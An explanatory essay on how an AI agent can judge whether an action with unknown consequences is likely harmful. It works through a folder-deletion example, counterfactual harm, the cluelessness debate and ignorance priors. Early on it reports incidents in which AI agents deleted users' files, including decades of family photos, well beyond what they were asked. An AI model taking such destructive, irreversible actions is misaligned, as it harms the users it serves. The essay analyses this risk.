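# Judging the Likely Harm of AI Actions Whose Full Consequences Are Unknown

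## What does it mean to call an action more likely harmful than beneficial?

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that chooses between actions, should choose when it cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. The textbook method is to list the possible results of each action, give each result a value and a probability, and compare the actions' probability-weighted average values. To do this, the agent needs a model of what causes what in the world, which may be held in a person's head, a spreadsheet or the weights of a neural network. No such model is complete, and the consequences it leaves out count towards the good or harm done just as much as those the agent foresaw.

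This problem comes up every day for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or spending money on someone's behalf. For example, a woman whose computer is nearly full might ask an agent to free some disk space. The agent finds a large folder. No installed program refers to it, no recent task touched it, and nothing else the agent knows of depends on it. The agent must decide whether to delete the folder, which would free enough space.

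Cases like this have gone badly. According to a developer, Nick Davidov, whose account Futurism reported, he asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and a script ran a delete command on a supposedly empty folder, erasing nearly two decades of family photographs. In the incident behind TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, the developer had asked only for a project's cache to be cleared. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 incidents and exploits, found harm outside the project the agent was working on in 42% of reports. These sources give no failure rate, because they cover only failures, while harmless deletions go unreported.

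### Splitting the effect in two

The total effect of deleting the folder is *m* + *e*. The modelled effect, *m*, is the part that the agent's model represents and assigns a value to, which here is the freed space. The unmodelled effect, *e*, is every real consequence that the model leaves out. The folder might hold the only copy of some photographs, or a script that a colleague runs once a year. Or it might hold a corrupted cache that keeps crashing the woman's editor, in which case *e* is positive and the deletion does more good than the agent had accounted for.

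Both parts are differences from a baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did not act. The action is harmful if *m* + *e* is below zero and beneficial if it is above. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, draw the same line for a whole agent: its baseline value is the value that people would get if nobody deployed it. They chose this because theoretical work on AI usually compares an agent with the best possible one, and falling short of the best need not hurt anybody. An agent that frees half the space it could have freed is a mediocre agent, not a harmful one. Nor is everything below the baseline a disaster. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which is detrimental but hardly catastrophic. (Whether inaction is always the right comparison is a separate dispute.)

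The folder either matters or it doesn't, so *e* has one definite value, but how much the agent knows about it can vary. A prior is the probability distribution an agent starts from, before it looks at the evidence in the case at hand. One can have a prior about the total size of *e* without any idea of what *e* consists of. Researchers commonly take the prior to express the agent's uncertainty, but Marklund and colleagues take it to express the uncertainty of the designer, who has to decide whether to deploy the agent at all. These priors can differ a good deal, so the judgement "this deletion is probably harmless" may be fair under one and rash under the other.

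### Probability, average and worst case

Let the freed space be worth one unit, so *m* = 1, and treat that figure as certain. Everything now depends on the distribution of *e*. Four possibilities:

| Unmodelled effect *e* | Probability of harm | Expected value | Level that the worst 1% of outcomes reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 16% | 1 | −1.3 |
| Wide: normal, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 46% | 1 | −22 |
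| Rare loss: 0 with probability 95%, −40 with probability 5% | 5% | −1 | −39 |
| Rare windfall: −2 with probability 90%, +40 with probability 10% | 90% | 3.2 | −1 |

The probability of harm is the chance that *m* + *e* falls below zero. With the narrow distribution, *e* has to fall more than one standard deviation below its mean to outweigh the known benefit, which happens about 16% of the time for a normal variable. With the wide distribution, *e* only has to fall more than a tenth of a standard deviation below its mean, and the probability rises to 46%. The known benefit is the same in both cases, but in the second it is small relative to the agent's uncertainty, so the action is almost as likely to be harmful as beneficial.

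The expected value (the average of the possible total effects, weighted by their probabilities) is 1 in both cases. The mean of *e* is zero, so widening the distribution adds as much to the good side as to the bad.

In the rare-loss case, deleting the folder is probably beneficial but harmful on average. Nineteen times in twenty the folder is junk and the woman gains one unit, but once in twenty it holds the photographs and she loses 39. The probability of harm is 5%, the lowest in the table, yet the average result is a loss of one unit: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 39 = −1. In the rare-windfall case, deleting the folder is very probably harmful but well worth doing. It nearly always causes a small nuisance, say an hour of rebuilding files, but occasionally it fixes a fault that has been crippling the machine.

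Calling an action "more likely harmful than beneficial" is a claim about probability only, and it does not settle what to do. If *e* is symmetric around zero, a positive *m* guarantees both that the probability of harm is below one half and that the expected value is positive. If the distribution is skewed, one can hold without the other.

The word "risk" adds to the confusion because it has several technical meanings. Sven Ove Hansson lists five in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), including the probability of an unwanted event and its statistical expectation, which is that probability multiplied by a measure of severity. The expectation sense is now standard in many disciplines, and some risk analysts accept no other. Someone who says the risk of deleting the folder is low could mean the 5% chance of a loss or the average loss, and in the rare-loss case only the chance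 is low. Hansson also notes that decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available, "under uncertainty" when they are partly or wholly missing, and sometimes "under ignorance" when there is no probabilistic information at all. Real decisions almost never belong in the first group, so the distributions in the table are a simplification.

Work on AI safety mostly uses expected values. For each way people might misuse a model, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a baseline. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) factors an agent's expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", or how widely people feel it. It also separates irreversible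 harm from reversible harm, on the ground that only prevention helps with irreversible harm, while reviewing actions and undoing damage do not. That is a reason to check the last column of the table even after working out the average, since a loss of 39 that a backup can restore within the hour should count as less than 39.

Averages matter most for an agent that will face the same kind of choice many times. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does next, given everything it has observed so far, such as "Delete any folder that no installed program refers to." If the agent applies this policy to a thousand folders of the rare-loss kind, about 950 owners gain one unit each and would be happy with the agent, while 50 lose 39 units each, for a net loss of 1,000 units.

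One reason an agent might adopt such a policy is that it optimises a proxy objective, a goal or score that imperfectly represents what people want. Gigabytes freed is a proxy for a computer that works and still holds its owner's files. The score doesn't include the photographs, so their loss ends up in *e*. Another reason is that current AI agents are largely learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The code of such a system need not contain a prior about folders or a policy for deleting them.

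### Worse off than she would have been

In ordinary speech, an action does harm when it makes the result worse than it would otherwise have been. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns that idea into a formula. Its example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two drugs that treat it. The mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. The harsh drug cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. Since 80% of patients survive on either drug, outcome statistics alone show no difference between them. But the mild drug causes no deaths, while 10% of patients on the harsh drug die who would have lived without it, because half of those who have the allergic reaction would have recovered untreated.

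On this definition, an action harms a person by the amount it leaves her worse off than some default action would have. If it leaves her better off, the harm is zero and the difference counts as benefit. The default is often inaction, but it need not be. A shop clerk who withholds golf clubs that a customer has paid for harms the customer, because handing them over is the default. A friend who doesn't give the customer any clubs has only failed to benefit him.

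For the folder, the harm is the size of *m* + *e* when that sum is negative, and zero otherwise. Averaging gives an expected harm of about 0.08 with the narrow distribution and 3.5 with the wide one. The expected benefits are 1.08 and 4.5, so expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected value, 1, in both cases. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected value over the default. An agent that maximises expected value will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit.

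Their remedy is a harm-aversion parameter, λ. The agent maximises expected value minus λ times expected harm, so it requires 1 + λ units of extra benefit for each extra unit of harm. At λ = 0 it is indifferent to harm in the sense just described. At λ = 1 the narrow deletion scores about 0.9 and the wide one about −2.5, so the agent deletes the folder in the narrow case and leaves it alone in the wide one, even though both deletions have the same expected value.

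A more familiar way for engineers to make an agent cautious is to penalise variance, the spread of outcomes around their average. This can lead to quite different choices. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the return by any factor up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and hand back $80. By default, the assistant leaves the investment alone.

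An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies Alice's investment by 20, so if she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, whatever weight it puts on the penalty. At low weights it multiplies the investment, and above a weight of about 0.0031 it cancels, because cancelling is the only option with no variance. The $10 trade leaves the market's swings in place, so it incurs the penalty even though those swings would have happened anyway. Cancelling leaves Alice worse off whenever the investment would have returned more than $80, which is 58% of the time.

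The harm-averse assistant never cancels. It takes the sure $10 when λ, the weight it gives to harm, is above about 11.9. Below that, it multiplies by 20, just as the assistant with no caution does. The concept of harm therefore doesn't make an agent careful by itself. Someone has to choose the weight, and in this example it must be large to make the assistant careful.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a rival to the counterfactual approach, defining harm in terms of causation and a default level of utility. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) raises a more statistical objection by showing that choosing treatments by their probability of harm can produce a circular ranking. In its hypothetical tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics are at least as likely to help as to harm a patient compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics are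 at least as likely to help as to harm compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would. This happens because the probability of harm ignores magnitude, so avoiding death and avoiding mild side effects each count as one benefit. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which always give a consistent ranking once someone has fixed the utilities.

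This is a strong objection to ranking actions by probability of harm. It is weaker against the λ rule, which weighs harms by size and, as long as the default stays fixed, gives every action a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular. Their other point does apply to the λ rule. Nobody ever observes the same patient both treated and untreated, so even a perfect trial only puts bounds on how many people a drug harmed. In an earlier exchange, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argued in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that, under their opponents' own minimal assumptions, the counterfactual analysis and the one based on experimental averages always agree about what is harmful. Sawant and Stensrud allow that the two can disagree once harms weigh more than equal benefits. λ gives harms this extra weight, so the remaining dispute is largely over the ethical question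 of whether a loss that the agent caused should count for more than a gain of the same size that it failed to provide.

The disk-space agent has less trouble with the unobservable alternative, since a folder it leaves alone will usually stay as it is. Its difficulty is that its model may be wrong or incomplete. Richens and colleagues derive their results on the assumption that the causal model is known, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a version of harm relative to an AI's internal model, which may be wrong. If the agent's model contains only *m*, the expected harm of deleting the folder is zero whatever the value of λ, so even an extremely harm-averse agent would delete the photographs. To avoid this, the agent needs a probability distribution for the effects its model leaves out, and the usual starting proposal is that unknown effects are as likely to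 be good as bad.

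## When can unknown effects be assumed to cancel out?

The idea that unknown effects cancel out comes from a debate in moral philosophy about consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman objected that people can foresee only a tiny part of what an act will lead to, so they can't use its consequences to decide what to do. In *The Cluelessness Objection*, Chappell (2023) gives the example of a doctor who saved a pregnant woman's life many centuries ago. Saving her seems clearly good, but she was an ancestor of Hitler.

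The effects of ordinary acts reach just as far. Someone who drives to work delays other travellers by a few seconds. Some of those travellers will conceive a child that day, and the delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, whose life alters the timing of further conceptions. Lenman called such unknowable consequences "invisible", and he thought that next to them the "visible" reason for saving a life was "a drop in the ocean". The step-by-step version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) reaches a very awkward conclusion. If only actual consequences count, nobody can say whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because it also changed who would be born.

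An act can change which people are conceived, and Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness* that the number of people whose identity depends on an act probably grows from one generation to the next. This counts against the old answer that effects fade with time, as J. J. C. Smart argued in 1973 when he compared them to ripples on a pond. G. E. Moore had suggested something similar in 1903.

An act's actual good and bad effects do not tend to balance out in the long run, even if they cancel on average. Suppose an act has many independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. Their sum is zero on average, but its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units for 100 effects to about 80 for 10,000.

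The deletion in the disk-space example has a known benefit of one unit. If it also has 100 of these unknown effects, their total has a standard deviation of 10, as in the wide case described earlier, and the deletion does more harm than good 46% of the time. With 10,000 effects, this rises to 49.6%. Greaves accepts the implication that nobody can justify a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) much above 50% that one act will turn out better than another.

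### The swap argument

Greaves replies to Lenman that an agent can choose well without knowing which act will turn out better, as long as it knows which has the higher expected value. Suppose one of two acts would lead to a 22nd century with an extra murderous dictator, and the other would lead to the same century without him. If the agent has no reason to think either act is more likely to lead to the dictator, it should give the two possibilities equal credence.

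Let *p* be the credence that A1 leads to E1 and A2 to E2, let *q* be the credence that they are swapped, and let *V*1 and *V*2 be the values of the two effects. Choosing A1 over A2 changes the value of the outcome by *V*1 − *V*2 in the first case and by *V*2 − *V*1 in the second. The expected change is therefore (*p* − *q*) × (*V*1 − *V*2), which is zero when *p* = *q*, no matter how terrible the dictator is. If the same holds for every unforeseeable effect, the difference in expected value between the two acts comes entirely from the effects that the agent can foresee.

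The formula also shows that even a small difference between *p* and *q* can make the unforeseeable part larger than the foreseeable part. If E1 and E2 differ by 10,000 units and *p* exceeds *q* by 0.001, the unforeseeable part comes to 10 units, ten times the value of the freed disk space.

The step from "no reason to favour either" to "equal credence" applies the principle of indifference, and Lenman attacked it on those grounds. The general form of the principle gives contradictory probabilities depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Greaves agrees that the general form fails, but this step needs only a restricted version, which covers possibilities that are exact counterparts of each other. For any story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a dictator through a chain of chance meetings, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does.

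Greaves admits that nobody has yet worked out how to state the right restrictions in general. But people can recognise clear cases, such as a coin about which they know only that it has two sides. Her other example is medicine, where she argues that anyone who rejected all indifference reasoning would have no grounds for trusting a doctor's estimate of what a test result means, because the statistics behind it start from a flat prior. (The coin is the stronger example. With enough data from a trial, the starting prior hardly matters.)

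Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, questions whether "if A1, then E1" is true or false in the way the swap argument seems to require. Suppose a man helps the old lady when he could have gone to the pub. If he had gone to the pub, the next coin toss might have come up heads and might not have, and Hájek thinks it absurd to insist on either. Determinism doesn't help much, because "gone to the pub" doesn't specify the millisecond at which he would have walked in, and on the usual account of conception a millisecond may be enough to change who exists. Hájek is mainly disputing the claim that there is a fact about which act would have had the better consequences. The swap argument can work without such a fact, as long as the dictator is equally probable whether the man helps the old lady or goes to the pub.

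Lenman also objected that the swap argument treats having no idea whether an act will be wonderful or catastrophic as if it were the same as knowing that the act makes no difference. Chappell replies that we should feel more anguish in the uncertain case, and wish harder for information, but choose in the same way. That is right for an agent that maximises expected value, but not for the harm-averse agent of Richens and colleagues, which subtracts a multiple of the expected harm from the expected value. The narrow and wide deletions had the same expected value, and with λ = 1 that agent carried out only the narrow one.

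So the swap removes unforeseeable effects from the difference in expected value but leaves them in the expected harm. An agent that gave extra weight to every harm its acts might cause over the coming centuries could hardly do anything, and there is an argument that cluelessness favours inaction for roughly this reason.

### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness. She contrasts it with complex cluelessness, which has three conditions. The agent has some reason to expect that A1's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be much better than A2's, it also has some reason to expect the reverse, and it is unclear how much weight each reason should get.

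Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Her slides for a talk on the subject assume a cost of $3,000 for each young child saved, or about $50 for each additional year of healthy life. Charity evaluators can estimate this direct benefit from data. But saving children also changes the size of the population, through their own survival, the children they go on to have, and the effect of lower child mortality on birth rates. The donation might also make citizens less inclined to demand health services from their own government. Greaves thinks these knock-on effects almost certainly add up to more than the 60 years the child gains, but she doesn't know whether they are good or bad.

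The swap fails here because the case for thinking the world overpopulated rests on different facts from the case for thinking it underpopulated, so exchanging "donate" and "don't donate" does not turn one into the other. No other principle justifies a credence of 50% either. Two inconclusive arguments that point in opposite directions may still differ in strength.

Greaves is much more tentative about what to do in such cases. Perhaps an agent should settle on some credence and maximise expected value with it, as an orthodox Bayesian would say, in which case complex cluelessness poses no special problem. Or perhaps its beliefs should be imprecise, represented by a set of probability distributions, some of which favour A1 and others A2. She also notes that choosing a degree course or a job meets the same three conditions, and most people make those decisions without feeling paralysed.

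### How firm is the line?

Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, had already defended treating unforeseeable consequences as cancelling out, but on different grounds. Mason concedes that nobody can justify the principle independently, but argues that practical reasoning cannot do without it, so anyone who gave it up would have to give up rationality altogether, not just consequentialism. Mason compares it to induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, which P. F. Strawson took to be part of being rational. If Mason is right, every agent has to use indifference somewhere. But particular uses of it can still be mistaken, just as some inductions are bad even though no agent can do without induction. Mason's defence therefore doesn't help an agent decide whether to use indifference for a particular folder.

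Chappell tries to do without any such principle. If an agent has no idea what the invisible consequences are, they don't count for or against anything, so the agent can decide on the visible reasons alone. Saving a child has an expected value of one life saved until a sceptic can show that some other estimate is better. Chappell applies this even to complex cases. It seems a fair reply to a sceptic with nothing specific to say, but it is a risky working rule for an agent. An agent whose model covers only disk space will see a benefit and no downside in deleting a full folder. How well the rule works depends on how hard the agent has looked for other consequences. In a note, Chappell allows that more investigation makes sense when more is at stake and when the uncertainty would be easier to resolve.

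Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, challenges the distinction between simple and complex cases by arguing that supposedly simple ones turn out to be complex on closer inspection. An old lady helped by a stranger may well tell her grandchildren about it. Research might show that children who hear such stories grow up more charitable and more sympathetic to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Some would then give to charities such as the bednet one, whose long-run effects are the standard complex case. There is no equally plausible story in which walking past the old lady has the same influence on her grandchildren.

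This is a good objection to the claim that *p* and *q* are exactly equal, but it is less clear that it makes every choice as hard as the bednets. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, also thinks Greaves's condition is too strict, but for a more everyday reason. Someone who helps the old lady is more likely to befriend her or fall in love with her son. Friederich proposes a looser test, under which cluelessness is simple if there is no reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of either act would systematically tend to be substantially better. This test allows a slight tendency in favor of one act, so the old lady remains a case of simple cluelessness unless somebody can show that her grandchildren's donations matter a lot. However, the unforeseeable part is now only roughly zero, and one has to judge what "substantially" means for the stakes at hand.

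According to Friederich, whether a case is simple or complex usually depends on how the act would cause its effects. A causal link is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would break it, and insensitive if it would hold across many circumstances. The link between flicking a switch and lighting a lamp is insensitive. It needs electricity and a working bulb, but it holds whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room. Suppose instead that helping the old lady causes two strangers to meet, and they have a son, Max. The link between helping her and Max's birth is extremely sensitive, because it depends on countless other details of the day's traffic.

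Sensitive links typically produce simple cluelessness, because an agent has no idea whether an act will make a given outcome more or less likely. To have actual reasons to fear or hope for an effect, an agent needs some notion of how the act would cause it, which usually requires a link stable enough to predict. Friederich grants that the distinction is vague and a matter of degree. Stable links can also produce simple cluelessness. Suppose Alice is hurrying to catch a boat and comes to a fork where she can't tell the two roads apart. Her choice very reliably determines whether she catches the boat, but her cluelessness is simple because she has no reason to prefer either road.

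Another reason to set sensitive effects aside, according to Friederich, is that calling the helper "the" cause of Max is arbitrary when a thousand other people on the road contributed just as much. The MIT notes discuss a related argument, that other people's choices and coincidences break the causal chain, but warn that it may stray too far from the spirit of consequentialism. Both arguments are about responsibility, so an agent that cares about total effects still needs the swap to set Max aside.

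People can study insensitive effects. If bednets do harm systematically, the harm should show up wherever the charity works. Friederich reports that GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, looked into four possible side effects: mosquitoes becoming resistant to the insecticide, damage to local markets for nets, unequal treatment within communities, and skilled workers leaving more urgent jobs. It judged none of them likely to outweigh the benefit. These findings leave the question of population open, but they turn part of a complex case into an ordinary empirical one. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) similarly argues against Lenman, on statistical grounds, that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that an agent can follow such a pattern without being able to trace the results of each act.

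### Deleting the folder or keeping it

In the example of the woman with the full disk, A1 is deleting the mysterious folder and A2 is keeping it. The unknown effects would cancel out only if, for every way deleting the folder could break something, there were an equally plausible and equally harmful way keeping it could break something.

Most of the effects an AI agent would cause by deleting a folder have counterparts that it would cause by keeping the folder. Suppose the deletion keeps the disk busy for two seconds, which delays an email. Two people then miss each other at a station, and as a result different people are alive in the 22nd century. If the agent keeps the folder, other emails go out at other moments, and these can also change who is alive then. The agent has no more reason to fear one future than the other, so it can leave these effects out of its expected value calculation.

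The risk to the family photographs is harder to cancel out. If the folder holds the only copy, deleting it destroys the photographs regardless of the traffic or the time of day. This link is about as insensitive as the one between a light switch and its light, though it depends on there being no backup rather than on a working bulb. An opposite effect would require that leaving the folder alone destroy the only copy of some photographs, and it is hard to think of a likely way for that to happen. A full disk might stop the woman's new pictures from saving, but if the agent has already counted that in the value of free space, it can't count it again among the unknowns.

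Keeping the folder also carries risks. A corrupted cache may keep crashing her editor, and a forgotten file of passwords may leak. These are reasons to delete it, but they arise through different mechanisms than the risks of deletion and differ in probability and severity. An agent that treats the two sides as equal because it can imagine harms on both is applying a principle of indifference where Greaves says no plausible version of it applies.

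The swap also fails when only one of the two mistakes can be corrected. If the agent keeps a folder that turns out to be junk, it can delete it tomorrow, and the woman has only gone without the space for a day, but if it deletes a folder that turns out to matter and no backup exists, it can't recover the folder. A recent backup makes the two mistakes much more alike.

Much of the confusion comes from treating "unmodelled" and "unforeseeable" as the same thing. In a footnote, Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if the agent has clear reason to think it more likely on one act than on another, however improbable it is on either. By that definition, the loss of the photographs is foreseeable whether its probability is 5% or 0.1%. But if the agent's model contains only disk space and links between programs, the loss is part of *e*, the unmodelled effect, and so is the late email. The swap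 argument applies to the email but not to the photographs, so an agent cannot assume that *e* averages zero just because its model leaves *e* out.

As evidence that the folder is safe, the agent has found no installed program that refers to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent began with a 30% credence that some program needs the folder, 10% that it holds personal files such as photographs, and 60% that it is junk. Suppose also that its search misses one program dependency in twenty, and that no program refers to personal files or junk. After an empty search, the chance that a program needs the folder drops to 2% and the chance that it is junk rises to 84%. The chance that the folder matters therefore falls from 40% to 16%, but the chance that it holds personal files rises from 10% to 14%.

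There are ways to weigh the reasons on each side, though the case may look like complex cluelessness. Somebody could take a few thousand folders that no program refers to, ask their owners what is in them, and find out how often deletion would have done harm. That would give the policy "delete any folder that no installed program refers to" the kind of track record that Burch-Brown's patterns of action need. The incident reports described earlier can't provide this track record because they leave out harmless deletions. The agent can also quickly open the folder and check what is in it, whereas nobody can check an action's effects in the 22nd century.

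The swap does work in one version of the choice, where the disk holds two folders with meaningless names, the same size and the same date, and the agent must delete exactly one. Any reason to worry about deleting the left-hand folder is then an equally good reason to worry about deleting the right-hand one. As at Alice's fork in the road, a great deal may depend on the choice, but the agent can only pick at random. However, the symmetry is only between the two deletions, so the agent can't use it to estimate the probability that either will do harm.

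## What probability of harm follows from knowing nothing?

An agent can sometimes use the swap argument to conclude that two unknown effects are equally probable, but not to work out how probable either one is. For that it needs an ignorance prior, a starting distribution meant to express that it knows nothing relevant. The oldest method for choosing one is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing favours one over another. Bernoulli and Laplace thought the principle too obvious to need a name, and John Maynard Keynes gave it its current name in 1921.

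The recipe's answer for the mysterious folder depends on how the agent lists the possibilities. If the list is "deleting it does harm" and "deleting it does good", the probability of harm is 1/2. If the agent adds "deleting it makes no difference", the probability drops to 1/3, although the agent has learned nothing about the folder.

A more detailed list doesn't help, because the probability of harm still depends on what the agent chooses to list. Suppose the folder holds 1,000 files, each of which somebody either needs or doesn't. That makes 2^1000 combinations, and only one of them contains no needed file, so if all are equally probable, deleting the folder is practically certain to do harm. If the agent instead lists every string of bits that could fill the folder, and treats those as equally probable, the deletion is practically certain to be harmless, because nearly all of the strings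 are noise that no program could open. Arguments that count the goals a trained AI system might have depend on the choice of list in the same way.

Treating every combination of needed and unneeded files as equally probable also stops the agent from learning. If it checks 999 of the 1,000 files and finds that nobody needs them, two combinations remain, one in which somebody needs the last file and one in which nobody does. These are still equally probable, so the agent gives the last file a 50% chance of being needed, the same as it gave the first. Most people would have concluded long before then that the folder was junk.

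### Restating the problem

Quantities that vary continuously cause similar trouble. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. Picking the chord's two ends at random on the circumference gives 1/3. Picking its distance from the centre at random gives 1/2, and picking its midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

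The agent would have the same problem estimating how bad a loss would be. Suppose it knows only that replacing the folder would take the woman between 1 and 100 hours. If every number of hours in that range is equally likely, there is a 91% chance that the job takes more than 10 hours. But the agent could just as well ask how many such folders she could replace per hour, which is between 0.01 and 1. If every rate in that range is equally likely, the chance that the job takes more than 10 hours is only 9%.

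To fix this, the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that an agent should give the same probabilities in two versions of a problem if it has the same knowledge in both. Let *x* be the number of hours and let *y* = 100/*x*, which also runs from 1 to 100. If the agent knows exactly as much about *y* as it does about *x*, the chance that *x* is above 10 must equal the chance that *y* is above 10. But *y* is above 10 exactly when *x* is below 10, so both chances are 50%.

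Such priors are called transformation-group priors, after the set of restatements that must leave them unchanged. Jaynes pointed out that Bertrand's puzzle doesn't give the circle's size or position, so the answer should stay the same if the circle is shrunk or moved slightly. Of the three methods, only the one that gives 1/2 passes this test.

But the agent must already know which restatements of the problem are equivalent. Jaynes's answer applies when someone throws long straws at the floor from too far away to aim at the circle, but not when a machine picks two random points on the circumference and joins them. Likewise, someone who knows that people usually replace lost folders within a couple of hours knows more about *x* than that it lies between 1 and 100, and so has no reason to treat *x* and *y* alike.

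For the probability of harm, the relevant restatement swaps good and bad by replacing the unmodelled effect *e* with −*e*. If the agent knows exactly as much about −*e* as about *e*, its prior is symmetric, so a harm of any size is as likely as a benefit of the same size. An agent that has never heard of computers might know equally little about both, but one that knows that the computer works, and that a person or program created the folder, may already have information it can use to distinguish good effects from bad ones.

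### A range in place of a number

An agent that finds all these numbers arbitrary can refuse to pick one and use imprecise probabilities instead. It then keeps a set of probability distributions, each of which gives a probability of harm, and these probabilities form a range, such as 0.2 to 0.7.

If deleting the folder gains one unit when it is harmless and loses one unit when it is harmful, the expected value of deletion is (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability of harm. This is 0.6 at *p* = 0.2 and −0.4 at *p* = 0.7. Keeping the folder has an expected value of zero, so deletion is better than keeping it at the low end of the range and worse at the high end.

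*A note against the maximality rule* describes and then criticises the rule that an agent should prefer one action to another only if the first has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Under this rule, the agent prefers neither deleting nor keeping. It can't settle the choice by taking the middle of the range, 0.45, because the probabilities in the range have no weights attached. If the agent gave them weights, it could average them, but it would then have a single precise probability again.

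Two options can be unranked without being equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus for deleting would make deleting the better option. But if the gain from a harmless deletion rises from 1 to 1.1, the expected value of deleting ranges from −0.37 to 0.68, and the options are still unranked.

The agent can often still decide what to do in this situation. Suppose it can open the folder first, which lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1, and that looking inside always shows whether deletion would do harm. If it then deletes only harmless folders, the expected value is (1 − *p*) − 0.1, which runs from 0.7 down to 0.2 over the range of *p*. Across that whole range, this is better than keeping the folder unopened, and better than deleting it unopened by *p* − 0.1, which is at least 0.1. The agent can therefore know that it should look first without deciding what *p* is.

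### Effects nobody has thought of

The calculations so far assume that the agent has a complete list of possibilities and is only unsure how probable they are. An agent that is unaware of a possibility hasn't thought of it at all. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) points out that an agent could reserve a little probability for what is missing if it knew which models of the world it had failed to consider, but then it would no longer be unaware of them.

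The agent can still add a "something else" entry and give it 5%. This makes the list logically complete, but the new entry is hard to use. To calculate an expected value, the agent needs to know how good or bad "something else" would be. To learn from evidence, it needs to know how probable that evidence would be if "something else" were true. Suppose it finds that somebody last opened the folder at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. It can judge whether that is more typical of photographs or of a program's cache, but not whether it is typical of "something else", because that entry doesn't specify what the folder holds.

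In *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) rejects the assumption that the catch-all, meaning everything the agent hasn't thought of, is as likely to favour an action as to count against it. He is writing about impartial altruists, who want to choose whatever has the best total consequences for everyone, however far away in space or time.

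DiGiovanni's argument has three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Second, someone who understands the consequences too coarsely has no basis for expecting this of either action. Third, everyone's understanding of any action's total consequences is that coarse. He concludes that nobody has an impartial reason, on balance, to prefer any action to any other, and that people should suspend judgement. He stresses that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide them.

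The case against symmetry supports the third premise. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds initially assumes that the catch-all is neutral. She then hears that such campaigns might help hostile AI systems win human sympathy and take over. This counts against her campaign, but it is also evidence about the considerations she hasn't heard of. Perhaps more of them are bad than she thought, or perhaps the bad ones are easier to find and she has now found most of them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these two updates cancelled exactly.

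To work out how much to update, she would need to know how she comes across considerations, and DiGiovanni thinks that process is biased in ways nobody can measure. People notice hypotheses that interest them and hear the ones their friends discuss, so the considerations they know about are not a random sample of those that exist.

Suppose an agent has thought of ten equally weighty considerations about an action, of which four point to harm and six to benefit. If it finds both kinds equally easily, its best estimate is that 40% of all such considerations point to harm. If it finds benefits three times as easily as harms, perhaps because it is looking for ways to finish its task, the estimate rises to 67%. If it finds harms three times as easily, perhaps because its training has made it look for dangers, the estimate falls to 18%. An agent that can't tell which of these cases it is in can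 only place the estimate between 18% and 67%, even if it has counted the ten considerations correctly.

Possibilities that people have thought of can also be too broadly defined to evaluate. In one example, DiGiovanni considers AI control, research on stopping AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad goals. In one set of estimates, this work lowers the chance of a permanent takeover by rogue AI by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a future under benevolent humans by 1 point. In the same estimates, a future under rogue AI is worth 0.7 on his scale. The research then has a net value of +0.0058 if a future under benevolent humans is worth 2, but −0.0122 if it is worth 0.2. He considers both 2 and 0.2 defensible because "a future under benevolent humans" covers an enormous variety of worlds.

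### How far the argument reaches

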